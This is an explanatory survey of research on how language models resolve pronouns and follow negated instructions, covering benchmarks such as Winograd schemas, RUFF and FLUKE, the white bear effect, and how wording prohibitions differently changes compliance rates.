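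In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a set of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as a test of machine intelligence. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance got 57.1% of the original 285 examples right in 2018, and a version of RoBERTa got 90.1% the next year. That version had been trained on WinoGrande, about 44,000 similar problems written by crowdworkers. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) counts several systems that had passed 90% by 2019.

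Few researchers took this as proof of common sense, because models might have relied on word associations or memory instead. In "The dog followed the van because it was hungry", a program can choose the dog just because "hungry" appears near "dog" more often than near "van". Levesque wanted questions that such counts couldn't answer, and WinoGrande used a program to filter out problems that word associations could solve, but neither could exclude every hint. The original examples are also on a public web page, so later models may have seen them in training.

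*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that models do well on standard co-reference tests but often fail when the conditions change slightly. Different tests also define co-reference differently and rank the same models in different orders. When *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) swapped who did what to whom in pronoun questions, even GPT-5 got one version right and the other wrong in 16.7% of cases. A high score on Winograd schemas therefore shows that a model usually picks the right person in such sentences, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model does so.

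### Adding a sentence about someone else

One way to separate reference from common sense is to tell the model which pronoun a person uses and see whether it keeps using it. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, call this pronoun fidelity. Their dataset, RUFF, contains over five million short stories built from templates, such as this one:

- **Introduction:** The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full.
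- **Added sentence:** The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early.
- **Sentence to complete:** The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns.

The right answer is "her". The stories cover 60 occupations and four pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and the neopronoun "xe", a recently coined alternative to "he" and "she". Each story has zero to five added sentences about a second person, who always uses a different pronoun from the first. Two people each filled in the blank in 600 stories and got 99.8% right.

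The researchers tested 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For most models, they filled the blank with each of the four pronouns and counted the version the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With no added sentence, the best model got 95% right. But these stories contain only one pronoun before the blank, so a model can succeed by copying it.

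Adding a single sentence lowered accuracy by 34 points on average. With that sentence added, copying the most recent pronoun always gives the wrong answer, which suggests that many of the earlier correct answers came from copying.

The effect of further sentences depended on the type of model. Decoder-only models, which include most chatbots, process each word using only the words before it. They got worse with each added sentence, and with five, Llama-2-70B was right only 37% of the time. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides, did worst with one added sentence and partly recovered as more were added. The best of them, MosaicBERT, still got 87% right with five, although it has only 137 million parameters.

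Added sentences introduce a rival pronoun, but they also increase the distance from the introduction, so a model might lose the earlier information. To separate the two effects, Gautam and colleagues examined the models' errors. A model that had lost the information should use its default pronoun, the one it predicts for that sentence without any context, which is usually "he". In decoder-only models, most errors instead repeated the second person's pronoun, and this share rose to almost 85% as sentences were added. These models therefore failed mainly because of the rival pronoun. BERT-large more often used its default pronoun once there were two or more added sentences.

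If anything, RUFF makes the task too easy. The first pronoun in the story is always the right one, and some sentences contain hints, such as a janitor who would have to mop the floor. The models tested are now old, so a leading model of late 2026 would probably do much better on stories this short. The longest story has only seven sentences, so RUFF doesn't measure how well a model keeps track of people over a long document.

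### How a model keeps two people apart

To complete these stories reliably, a model has to store which pronoun goes with which person, which researchers call binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies a simpler version of the problem. If a text describes a green square and a blue circle, the model must link "green" to the square. The paper found that models attach "binding ID vectors" to their internal representations of the shapes and colours. These vectors work roughly like tags. "Square" and "green" share one tag, "circle" and "blue" share another, and a question about the square retrieves the colour with the same tag.

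All sufficiently large models in the two families studied, Pythia and LLaMA, worked this way. The closer two tags are in the model's internal space, the harder it is for the model to tell them apart. This is one way a model could confuse two people.

A model can also pick the right name without representing who did what to whom. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. This works well for sentences of this form, but it depends on one name being repeated.

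*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that they combine three methods. If a text lists ten people and what each one drinks, a model can recall Ann's drink by its position in the list, by its link to the name "Ann", or by a direct pointer to the drink itself. Position worked well for items near the beginning or end of the list but was unreliable in the middle, where the models needed the other two methods. A person introduced halfway through a long prompt may therefore be easier to confuse with someone else, though these tasks didn't involve pronouns.

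### Interference inside the model

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the cause of the errors on RUFF in ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In their main example, a technician uses "they", a customer uses "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. Three mechanisms favour different answers. Binding favours "they", recency favours "she" because it is the last pronoun in the text, and the stereotype of a technician favours "he".

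The researchers modelled the choice of pronoun by adding up the scores that each mechanism gives to the pronoun it favours. These totals work like logits. The scores below are invented.

| Mechanism | Score it adds | Customer uses "she" | Customer uses "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 1 | they | they |
| Recency | 2 | she | he |
| Stereotype | 1 | he | he |
| Resulting probabilities | | they 21%, she 58%, he 21% | they 11%, she 4%, he 84% |

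The binding mechanism is equally strong in both cases, but the model chooses another pronoun over "they" each time. It does worst when the customer also uses "he", because recency and the stereotype then lead to the same wrong answer.

To check that the mechanisms exist, Trinley and colleagues used a form of activation patching, copying parts of a model's activations from one story into another. If the copied part carries the technician's bound pronoun, for example, the answer should change to the pronoun from the other story. They found parts that had the expected effect for all three mechanisms, but the reliability varied between models. The parts for binding and for the stereotype overlapped, perhaps because both link a pronoun to an occupation.

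They then fitted the sum to the models' behaviour. The similarity between its predicted probabilities and the models' actual ones ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out binding lowered the similarity by at most 0.024 and sometimes raised it, so they concluded that most models rely mainly on recency and stereotypes.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the similarity stays high whichever mechanisms are left out. With binding alone, it was still above 0.86 in nine of the ten models, so the measure apparently can't separate the three mechanisms very sharply.

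Experiments on attention heads give more direct evidence of competition. On stories that test whether a model retrieves the pronoun tied to an occupation, switching off 11 heads in the smallest OLMo-2 model cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by about 7 points. On stories designed to isolate the copying of recent pronouns, switching off a single head in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Apparently, Qwen2.5-7B had the information it needed to answer correctly, but a copying head interfered. Each of these figures comes from only 50 stories, and in several other models switching off the copying heads lowered accuracy instead.

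This resembles the failures on "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the models responded to the "not" but a familiar association outweighed it. How a model interprets a written rule therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as the rule's wording. For example, "Do not share her file unless he agrees" is riskier if the last man mentioned before it is the doctor rather than Anna's husband.

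### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before answering could first write down who uses which pronoun. Asking older models to think step by step made them worse at pronoun fidelity, but training a model to reason may work better. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions of them trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. The models had to identify who a pronoun refers to in three datasets and choose the pronoun that belongs in a blank in three others.

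Accuracy improved on all six datasets, by a relative 31% on average (equivalent to a rise from 40% to about 52%). But a second person in the story still lowered accuracy, and most of the retrained models did only slightly better than chance when they had to choose between two people.

Much of the gain may come from learning to follow instructions. Five of the six original models were base models, which often failed to give a usable answer. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was already instruction-tuned. It gained less on questions about who a pronoun refers to and got worse on two of the three fill-in-the-blank datasets. Gautam also compared the retrained Qwen models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Reasoning training helped more than instruction tuning with working out who a pronoun refers to, but less with filling in the blank.

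The scoring method may also be partly responsible for the low scores. A program marked an answer wrong if it mentioned the other person, so "William, not Kenneth" would fail even if William was the correct answer. Gautam checked 720 answers by hand to estimate how often the program made mistakes, and the improvement appeared in that sample too.

The written reasoning looked plausible in 78% of the sampled answers that reasoning training had corrected. Some models, however, reached the right answer through very odd reasoning. In one story, Keith's pronouns were "co/co/cos/coself". The model generated reasoning that "co" probably meant a couple of people and that Keith wanted to go out with a couple of friends, and on that basis it correctly filled the blank with "co".

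Reasoning may not matter much when the task is easy. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that process images, found that linking a pronoun to something in a picture was one of its easier tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently help and slightly lowered some models' scores.

### Gender and less common pronouns

Researchers test for gender bias by changing only the gender of the pronoun in a sentence. In "The driver told the passenger that he could pay with cash", the pronoun refers to the passenger, and it still does if "he" becomes "she". A model that changes its answer is relying on an assumption about the gender of drivers. Two test sets from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, use sentences like this to detect when a system links pronouns to occupations by stereotype.

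Gender can affect accuracy even when it gives no clue to the answer. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used sentences about two people of the same gender, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". The models could name either person, with "definitely" or "probably", or say the sentence was ambiguous. The scores below count only "definitely" followed by the right name.

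| | Female names and pronouns | Male names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.1% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 52.3% |

The models' gap of 17 to 19 points is much larger than people's. But the scoring counts "probably" as wrong, so the models may have answered "probably" more often about women without choosing the wrong woman more often.

Older models made far more errors with singular "they" and neopronouns than with "he" and "she". The MISGENDERED benchmark states a person's pronouns and then asks the model to fill in a blank about that person. Models from before 2023 were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) updates the benchmark and tests five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4. It reports notable improvements, especially for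 "he", "she" and "they", but accuracy on neopronouns was still inconsistent. The test items mention only one person, so they don't test interference.

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task. Given "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often", the model had to choose whether Alex was male, female or non-binary. The expected answer is non-binary, but models sometimes relied on the name instead of the pronoun. The expected answer depends on a convention, since a pronoun doesn't strictly determine a person's gender. Filling in the blanks is therefore the better test of whether a model uses the pronoun it was given.

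### When nobody could say who "she" is

In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving. Shore and colleagues tested whether models can name the right person in 962 sentences that favour one person, and report ambiguity in 968 that don't. They tried several prompts. One contained only the sentence and a question such as "Who is moving abroad?" Another added a rule to answer "Ambiguous" if the question was ambiguous. A third included an instruction to "wait" and consider whether the context could resolve the ambiguity.

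| | Right person, clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed, unclear sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with the rule | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, with the rule | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to "wait" | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| o3, with the rule | 41.6% | 73.2% |

Without the rule, both models resolved the pronoun in most of the clear sentences and treated most of the unclear ones as clear. The rule had almost no effect on Llama. With it, GPT-4o identified most of the unclear sentences but also called many clear ones ambiguous, so its accuracy on the clear ones fell by more than half. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed the same pattern. The one-sentence rule should have changed GPT-4o's answers only for unclear sentences, but it shifted them in general. The list of rules for duplicate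 questions may have had a similar effect.

People's advantage over the models is smaller than the table suggests. People could answer "probably Amanda", which the researchers counted as correct in clear sentences and as noticing the ambiguity in unclear ones. Under the rule, the models had no such middle option. If only "definitely" counts in the clear sentences, people score 50.9%, not far above GPT-4o's 41.9%. The clear sentences also aren't completely clear, since Joshua could have been the one who wanted to ask a question. GPT-4o was therefore partly right to hesitate, though this hardly justifies a score of 5.2%.

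Smaller models can also recognise ambiguity without acting on it. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on sentences where "it" could refer to more than one object. When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both models always said yes for these sentences, and they correctly said no for 97.7% of clear sentences. But when asked what "it" referred to in the ambiguous sentences, they almost never chose the option for an ambiguous pronoun.

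More recent models also tend to guess, although the evidence comes from unclear requests in general rather than from pronouns. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could ask a simulated user for clarification but usually tried to answer straight away, often on a wrong assumption. The models weren't told in their prompts that a request might be ambiguous.

A model given the rule "If a patient brings a relative, ask whether they consent" will therefore probably take "they" to mean either the patient or the relative without asking which. Writing "ask whether the patient consents" removes the ambiguity, and replacing "her" and "he" with names does the same for the rule about Anna's file.

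## Instructions that say what not to do

A model that overlooks the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" gives a useless answer. But if it overlooks the "not" in "Do not tell callers where a patient lives", it does what the developer wanted to prevent.

Models now follow most simple prohibitions. They break them more often when the forbidden output is the obvious thing to write, which is consistent with the failures on amphibians and Madrid. A model can also read a prohibition correctly and still break it, so it is hard to tell how many violations come from misreading "not".

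### Asking for a wrong answer

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested instructions that reverse a whole task. They gave models 300 questions from each of nine standard tests. One kind of prompt asked for a correct answer or a natural ending to a story, and the other asked for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending. The main models were versions of GPT-3 and OPT, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

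Larger models did better on the normal prompts but worse on the reversed ones. Probably none of the models was following the reversed instruction, and the larger ones knew more right answers to give by mistake. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer and ignores the word "incorrect". If it knows 60% of the answers, it scores 60% on the normal prompts and 40% on the reversed ones. A larger model that knows 80% scores 80% and 20%. Each model's two scores average 50%, which is about what Jang and colleagues found. The larger models' lower scores on the reversed prompts may not mean, then, that they are worse at following such instructions.

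Three 13-year-olds also answered some of the questions, and even with the best method for improving them, the models scored about 31 points lower than the children on average. Training small models on reversed prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered their scores on normal prompts by about as much.

The researchers suggest that large models treat a rare negation word like "not" as a grammatical error and ignore it. But their reversed prompts used "incorrect", "inappropriate" and "unnatural", never "not", so the experiment is better evidence about negative prefixes than about "do not".

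### Should he rob the store?

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) audited models without prohibiting them from doing anything, so its results don't show that newer models are just as bad at following prohibitions. Hasan and colleagues' summary of the audit can give that impression, because they report that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

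Elkins and Chun asked 16 models about 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals about what he should do. They put each proposal to each model 30 times. They counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed that he should rob the store or disagreed that he should not.

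The table shows the average endorsement rates over all 14 dilemmas, using the robbery as the example.

| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

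The "open-source models" in the summary are four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The 77% is the share of "should not" proposals they disagreed with. They agreed with the other 23%, and with 24% of the "should" proposals. A model that ignored the word "not" would produce this pattern, but so would one that disagreed with most proposals whatever they were.

The individual dilemmas don't fit either explanation very well. In the robbery dilemma, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and never agreed with "should not". In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models scored 100% for both "should fire" and "should not fire", which means they consistently agreed with firing and disagreed with not firing. Elkins and Chun take these scores as a sign that the models ignored the "not", but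 a model that ignored it would have agreed with both proposals and scored 0% on the second.

The 100% result for compound negation is even less informative. A model that disagrees with "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store" may be reacting to the idea of not saving the daughter. Elkins and Chun warn that this wording changes more than the negation.

They also had two people read 198 of the responses, including the reasoning each model gave after its decision. Of the 102 that the scoring had counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed the action. Adjusting for this, they estimate that models of all kinds endorsed the action in 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a similar audit, reports rates of 80% and 97% for open models under the two negated wordings. It also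 counts disagreement as endorsement, so its figures need the same caution.

The commercial models varied a lot in how much the wording changed their answers. Elkins and Chun calculated the gap between each model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four wordings. It was 18 points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some groups of models were also very unstable on particular dilemmas. For example, the US models' endorsement of the robbery went from 40% with "should" to 98% with "should not".

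The audit shows that the wording of a moral question can change a model's answer, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot for advice. But Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether models obey instructions.

### Does naming a word make a model say it?

Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed in 1987 that people who try not to think about a white bear tend to think about it more. A prohibition might affect a language model similarly, because it puts the forbidden word into the text that the model continues from.

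In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. One of their prompts is a request for a text about farm animals, followed by "Do not mention sheep" and a sentence about cows and pigs. They varied the length of the text after the prohibition from 0 to 1,024 tokens and measured the probability the model assigned to the forbidden word at the end.

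In most of the models, the forbidden word was much more probable soon after the prohibition than after the longest intervening texts. The effect was strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic, as in the farm example. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 attention heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect.

The researchers call this effect "ironic rebound", but the comparison can't show that the "not" caused it. A word that has just appeared in a text is usually more likely to appear again, so "Do mention sheep" would presumably make "sheep" more probable too. Mann and colleagues also measured probabilities, not what the models wrote, and a word can become many times more probable and still be too unlikely to appear.

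Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, made a more useful comparison. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and either told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or said nothing about bears. They then trained simple classifiers to detect the idea of a white bear in the model's internal activity.

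The classifiers detected the idea most strongly when the prompt asked for it, less strongly when the prompt forbade it, and least when the prompt didn't mention it. So naming a forbidden thing makes it more available to the model than leaving it out. But the signal was still weaker than when the prompt asked for the idea, so the model wasn't just treating "do not mention" as "mention".

The model's writing differed even more clearly. It used the word in 48.3% of its responses when told to, in 10.0% when the prompt left the subject out, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may understate how often the model used the forbidden word, because the researchers excluded responses that broke the prohibition from their analyses of forbidden concepts. The remaining responses were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden topic than responses to prompts that never mentioned it. For example,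 models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

### Playing Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, often the most natural ones. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave two open models 194 cards from the Italian version. The prompt listed the forbidden words and ruled out other words with the same root.

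| Model | Valid descriptions, no prohibition | Valid descriptions, with prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | not given | 97.4% |

The prohibition nearly tripled the share of valid descriptions in both models for which the table gives a comparison, so naming the words did not mainly make the models more likely to use them. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b never used a forbidden word itself, and its few mistakes were related forms of one. Reasoning may have helped so much because a model can draft a description, check it for forbidden words and rewrite it before answering.

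### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

A Taboo player can usually find another way to describe the word, but a prohibition is harder to obey when only one answer seems right. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 short questions. One was "The capital of France is ___", with instructions to answer in exactly one English word and not to use "Paris".

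Rana first measured the probability the model assigned to the word without the prohibition, then added the prohibition and collected 16 answers to each question.

| Probability of the word without the prohibition | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5.4% |
| 20 to 40% | 14.1% |
| 40 to 60% | 21.4% |
| 60 to 80% | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 43.9% |

The prohibition worked to some extent even in the last row, since without it the model would have used the word in at least 80% of its answers. Rana fitted this curve to the results, where *P*₀ is the probability without the prohibition:

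probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

This gives about 5% for a word the model would never have used anyway and 45% for a word it was certain to use. The curve fits the averages well, but individual questions varied widely around it.

When the model gave its single most probable answer to each question, it broke the prohibition 624 times. In 27% of these failures, the prohibition made the forbidden word more probable, which fits the white bear idea. In 40%, it lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to prevent the failure. In the other 33%, it lowered the probability by 10 points or less, so the model may have largely ignored the prohibition.

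Even the 27% overstates how often naming the word caused the failure, because the prohibition also made the word more probable in 13% of the questions where the model obeyed. Rana found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so greater attention to the word is not a good explanation for the failures.

The failures resembled those on negated questions, where a correction was present but too weak. Here, the model's internal activity differed between successes and failures only in the last six of its 28 layers.

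Rana's questions also make the model choose between answering correctly and obeying the prohibition. If it must complete "The capital of France is" with one word and can't use "Paris", it has no correct answer. Some of the violations may come from the model putting accuracy ahead of the prohibition. A person given the same instructions might also say "Paris", or ask what the question was for.

### Reversing one condition in an instruction

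Otmakhova and colleagues included instructions in FLUKE, their set of tests that make small changes to existing prompts. They took the instructions from IFEval, a collection of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check. One prompt asks for a résumé in which words in all capital letters appear less than 10 times. The negated version changes "less" to "more".

Negation turned a success into a failure, or a failure into a success, in 22 to 24% of cases for each of the five models, including GPT-5 at 23%. The average across every kind of change, from spelling mistakes to dialect, was 10.5%. Telling GPT-5 what kind of change had been made to a prompt didn't consistently help.

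These numbers are less alarming than they look. A model counts as unstable if it succeeds at either the original task or the negated one but fails the other, and the two tasks may not be equally hard. One might require a résumé with more than ten words in capitals, and the other a résumé with fewer than ten. A model could understand both requirements but have more trouble meeting one of them. To isolate the effect of the wording, a test has to ask for the same thing in different ways.

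### The same demand in different words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, did this with answers of an exact length. They gave 100 short tasks to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stated the length requirement in six ways. These are the results for 11 of the models, with eight words as the example:

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
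|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |

AI developers commonly advise people to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. "Answer using exactly eight words" did about ten points better than "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", which supports that advice. But the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the plain instruction, so the word "not" can't be the whole problem.

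Zhan and colleagues then tried two clumsier positive instructions with nine of the models. "Answer using exactly eight words" scored 54.9% with this group, while the clumsier "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words" scored 48.2% and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" scored 36.7%. The last one has no negation, yet it did only slightly better than "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", which scored 33.8%.

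In both experiments, every instruction that contained the phrase "exactly eight words" did better than every instruction that didn't. Perhaps a compact description of the desired answer helps, with or without a "not" in front of it. But this pattern was noticed only after the fact and could have other causes, such as how natural each sentence sounds.

The advice also doesn't hold everywhere. When Zhan and colleagues asked for output in JSON, the wording again affected the results, but in a different direction.

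Other evidence for the advice is indirect. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models writing code followed over 99% of the rules that matched their default behavior, and followed rules that went against it 9.3 points less often. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a prohibition requires the model to suppress something it was about to do. But people mostly forbid things a model would otherwise do, so prohibitions tend to go against its default behavior. A positive rule that goes against the same default might be just as hard to follow, and the paper didn't test whether adding "use Z instead" helps.

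Older models may also have had trouble with negative phrases because their training contained so few. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions whose templates are all positive. They added phrases like "without generating unrelated text", which shouldn't change the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this lowered the score of the 20-billion-parameter model FLAN-UL2 from 53.1% to 48.8%. When the phrase named something connected with the task, as in "without generating unrelated questions", the average score fell to 33.3%. The study didn't compare these phrases with a harmless positive one, so any unfamiliar addition might have had this effect. The study also included two of the Flan-T5 models that did worse on duplicate questions when given a list of rules, and their scores fell too.

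### One rule in three wordings

Suppose a clinic doesn't want its assistant to recommend medicines. The developer could write the rule in any of these ways:

- **Prohibition:** "Do not recommend a medicine."
- **Positive instruction:** "If a patient asks what to take, refer them to the pharmacist."
- **Prohibition with an exception:** "Do not recommend a medicine unless a doctor has prescribed it."

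The prohibition covers every situation but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. "Ibuprofen" is the obvious answer when a patient asks what to take for a headache, so Rana's model did worst on cases like this.

The positive instruction gives the model something else to write and contains no "not" for the model to miss. But it covers fewer cases. If a patient only says that they have a headache, the model can suggest ibuprofen without breaking the rule. "Do not recommend a medicine. Refer the patient to the pharmacist instead" would cover this case and still give the model an alternative, though none of the experiments here tested that combination.

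As in the rule about Anna's file, "unless" adds a second negation, so a model can misread the rule in several ways:

| How the model reads the rule | A doctor has prescribed it | No doctor has prescribed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | may recommend it | must not recommend it |
| Misses "not" | has no instruction to recommend it | recommends it |
| Reads "unless" as "if" | must not recommend it | may recommend it |
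| Misses the exception | must not recommend it | must not recommend it |

A developer who tests only medicines that no doctor has prescribed won't notice the mistake in the last row. Testing both situations is safer, and so is writing a separate instruction for each: "If a doctor has prescribed the medicine, you may recommend it. For any other medicine, refer the patient to the pharmacist."

### Telling a misread "not" from other causes

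If the clinic's assistant recommends ibuprofen anyway, the developer can't tell why from that one answer. Changing one thing at a time would narrow down the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads "not" | "Do not mention X" and "Mention X" | Similar answers to both |
| Naming X makes it more likely | A prohibition that names X and one that describes it | Fewer violations when the prompt doesn't name X |
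| The model strongly favours X | Prohibitions on likely and unlikely words | More violations for likely words |
| Another instruction competes | The prohibition with and without the other instruction | Fewer violations without it |
| The prompt is too long | Positive and negative versions of a rule in short and long prompts | Both versions fail more often in the long prompt |
| The task itself is hard | Positive and negative versions of the same demand | Both versions fail about equally often |

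Ramnauth and Scassellati found that Llama-3.1-8B treated "include" and "do not mention" very differently, which suggests that it was not simply misreading the instruction. Rana's results show that a strong preference for the forbidden word matters, but not how much of the remaining failures comes from also requiring a one-word answer. Dropping that requirement would help separate the two causes, because the model could then write "the city on the Seine". Rana also recommends forbidding a category, such as "any cities", instead of naming "Paris", but leaves testing this to future work.

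Zhan and colleagues' experiment shows why a positive version of an instruction is a useful control. Models broke "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" 61% of the time, but they also missed the target about half the time when the instruction was positive. Most of the failures therefore came from the difficulty of writing an answer of exactly the right length, and the negative wording added about ten percentage points.

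Tests of long prompts need the same control, because the earlier experiments on lists of rules showed that models also break positive rules when there are many of them. A prohibition in a long prompt may have failed because of its wording, its position or the other rules around it. Only by testing a positive rule in the same place can we tell whether the wording was the cause.

### Newer models and reasoning

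The problem seems to be shrinking, at least for simple prohibitions. The 2022 models scored about the same as if they had ignored the reversed prompts, whereas gpt-oss-20b with reasoning followed the rules of Taboo on 97.4% of cards. The tests are very different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Reasoning accounts for some of the progress. It raised gpt-oss-20b's share of valid Taboo descriptions by 25 points. In Elkins and Chun's audit, the gap between Grok 4.1's highest and lowest endorsement rates was 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it. When part of a school maths problem in FLUKE was negated, GPT-5's answer went from right to wrong or the reverse in 7% of cases, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

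On FLUKE's writing instructions, though, negation affected GPT-5 almost as often as GPT-4o, in 23% of cases compared with 24%. In the most recent results, from Zhan and colleagues, the wording still changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with "Answer using exactly eight words" but fifth with "Use no word count except eight". Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, so a model that could count its words before answering might be affected less.

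When a rule only bans particular words, a developer can enforce it without relying on the model to understand "not". Candussio and colleagues also blocked Gemma 3 4B from generating the forbidden words, which raised its share of valid descriptions from 91.2% to 98.5%. Blocking words won't work for "Do not recommend a medicine", because no list of words covers every way of recommending one.
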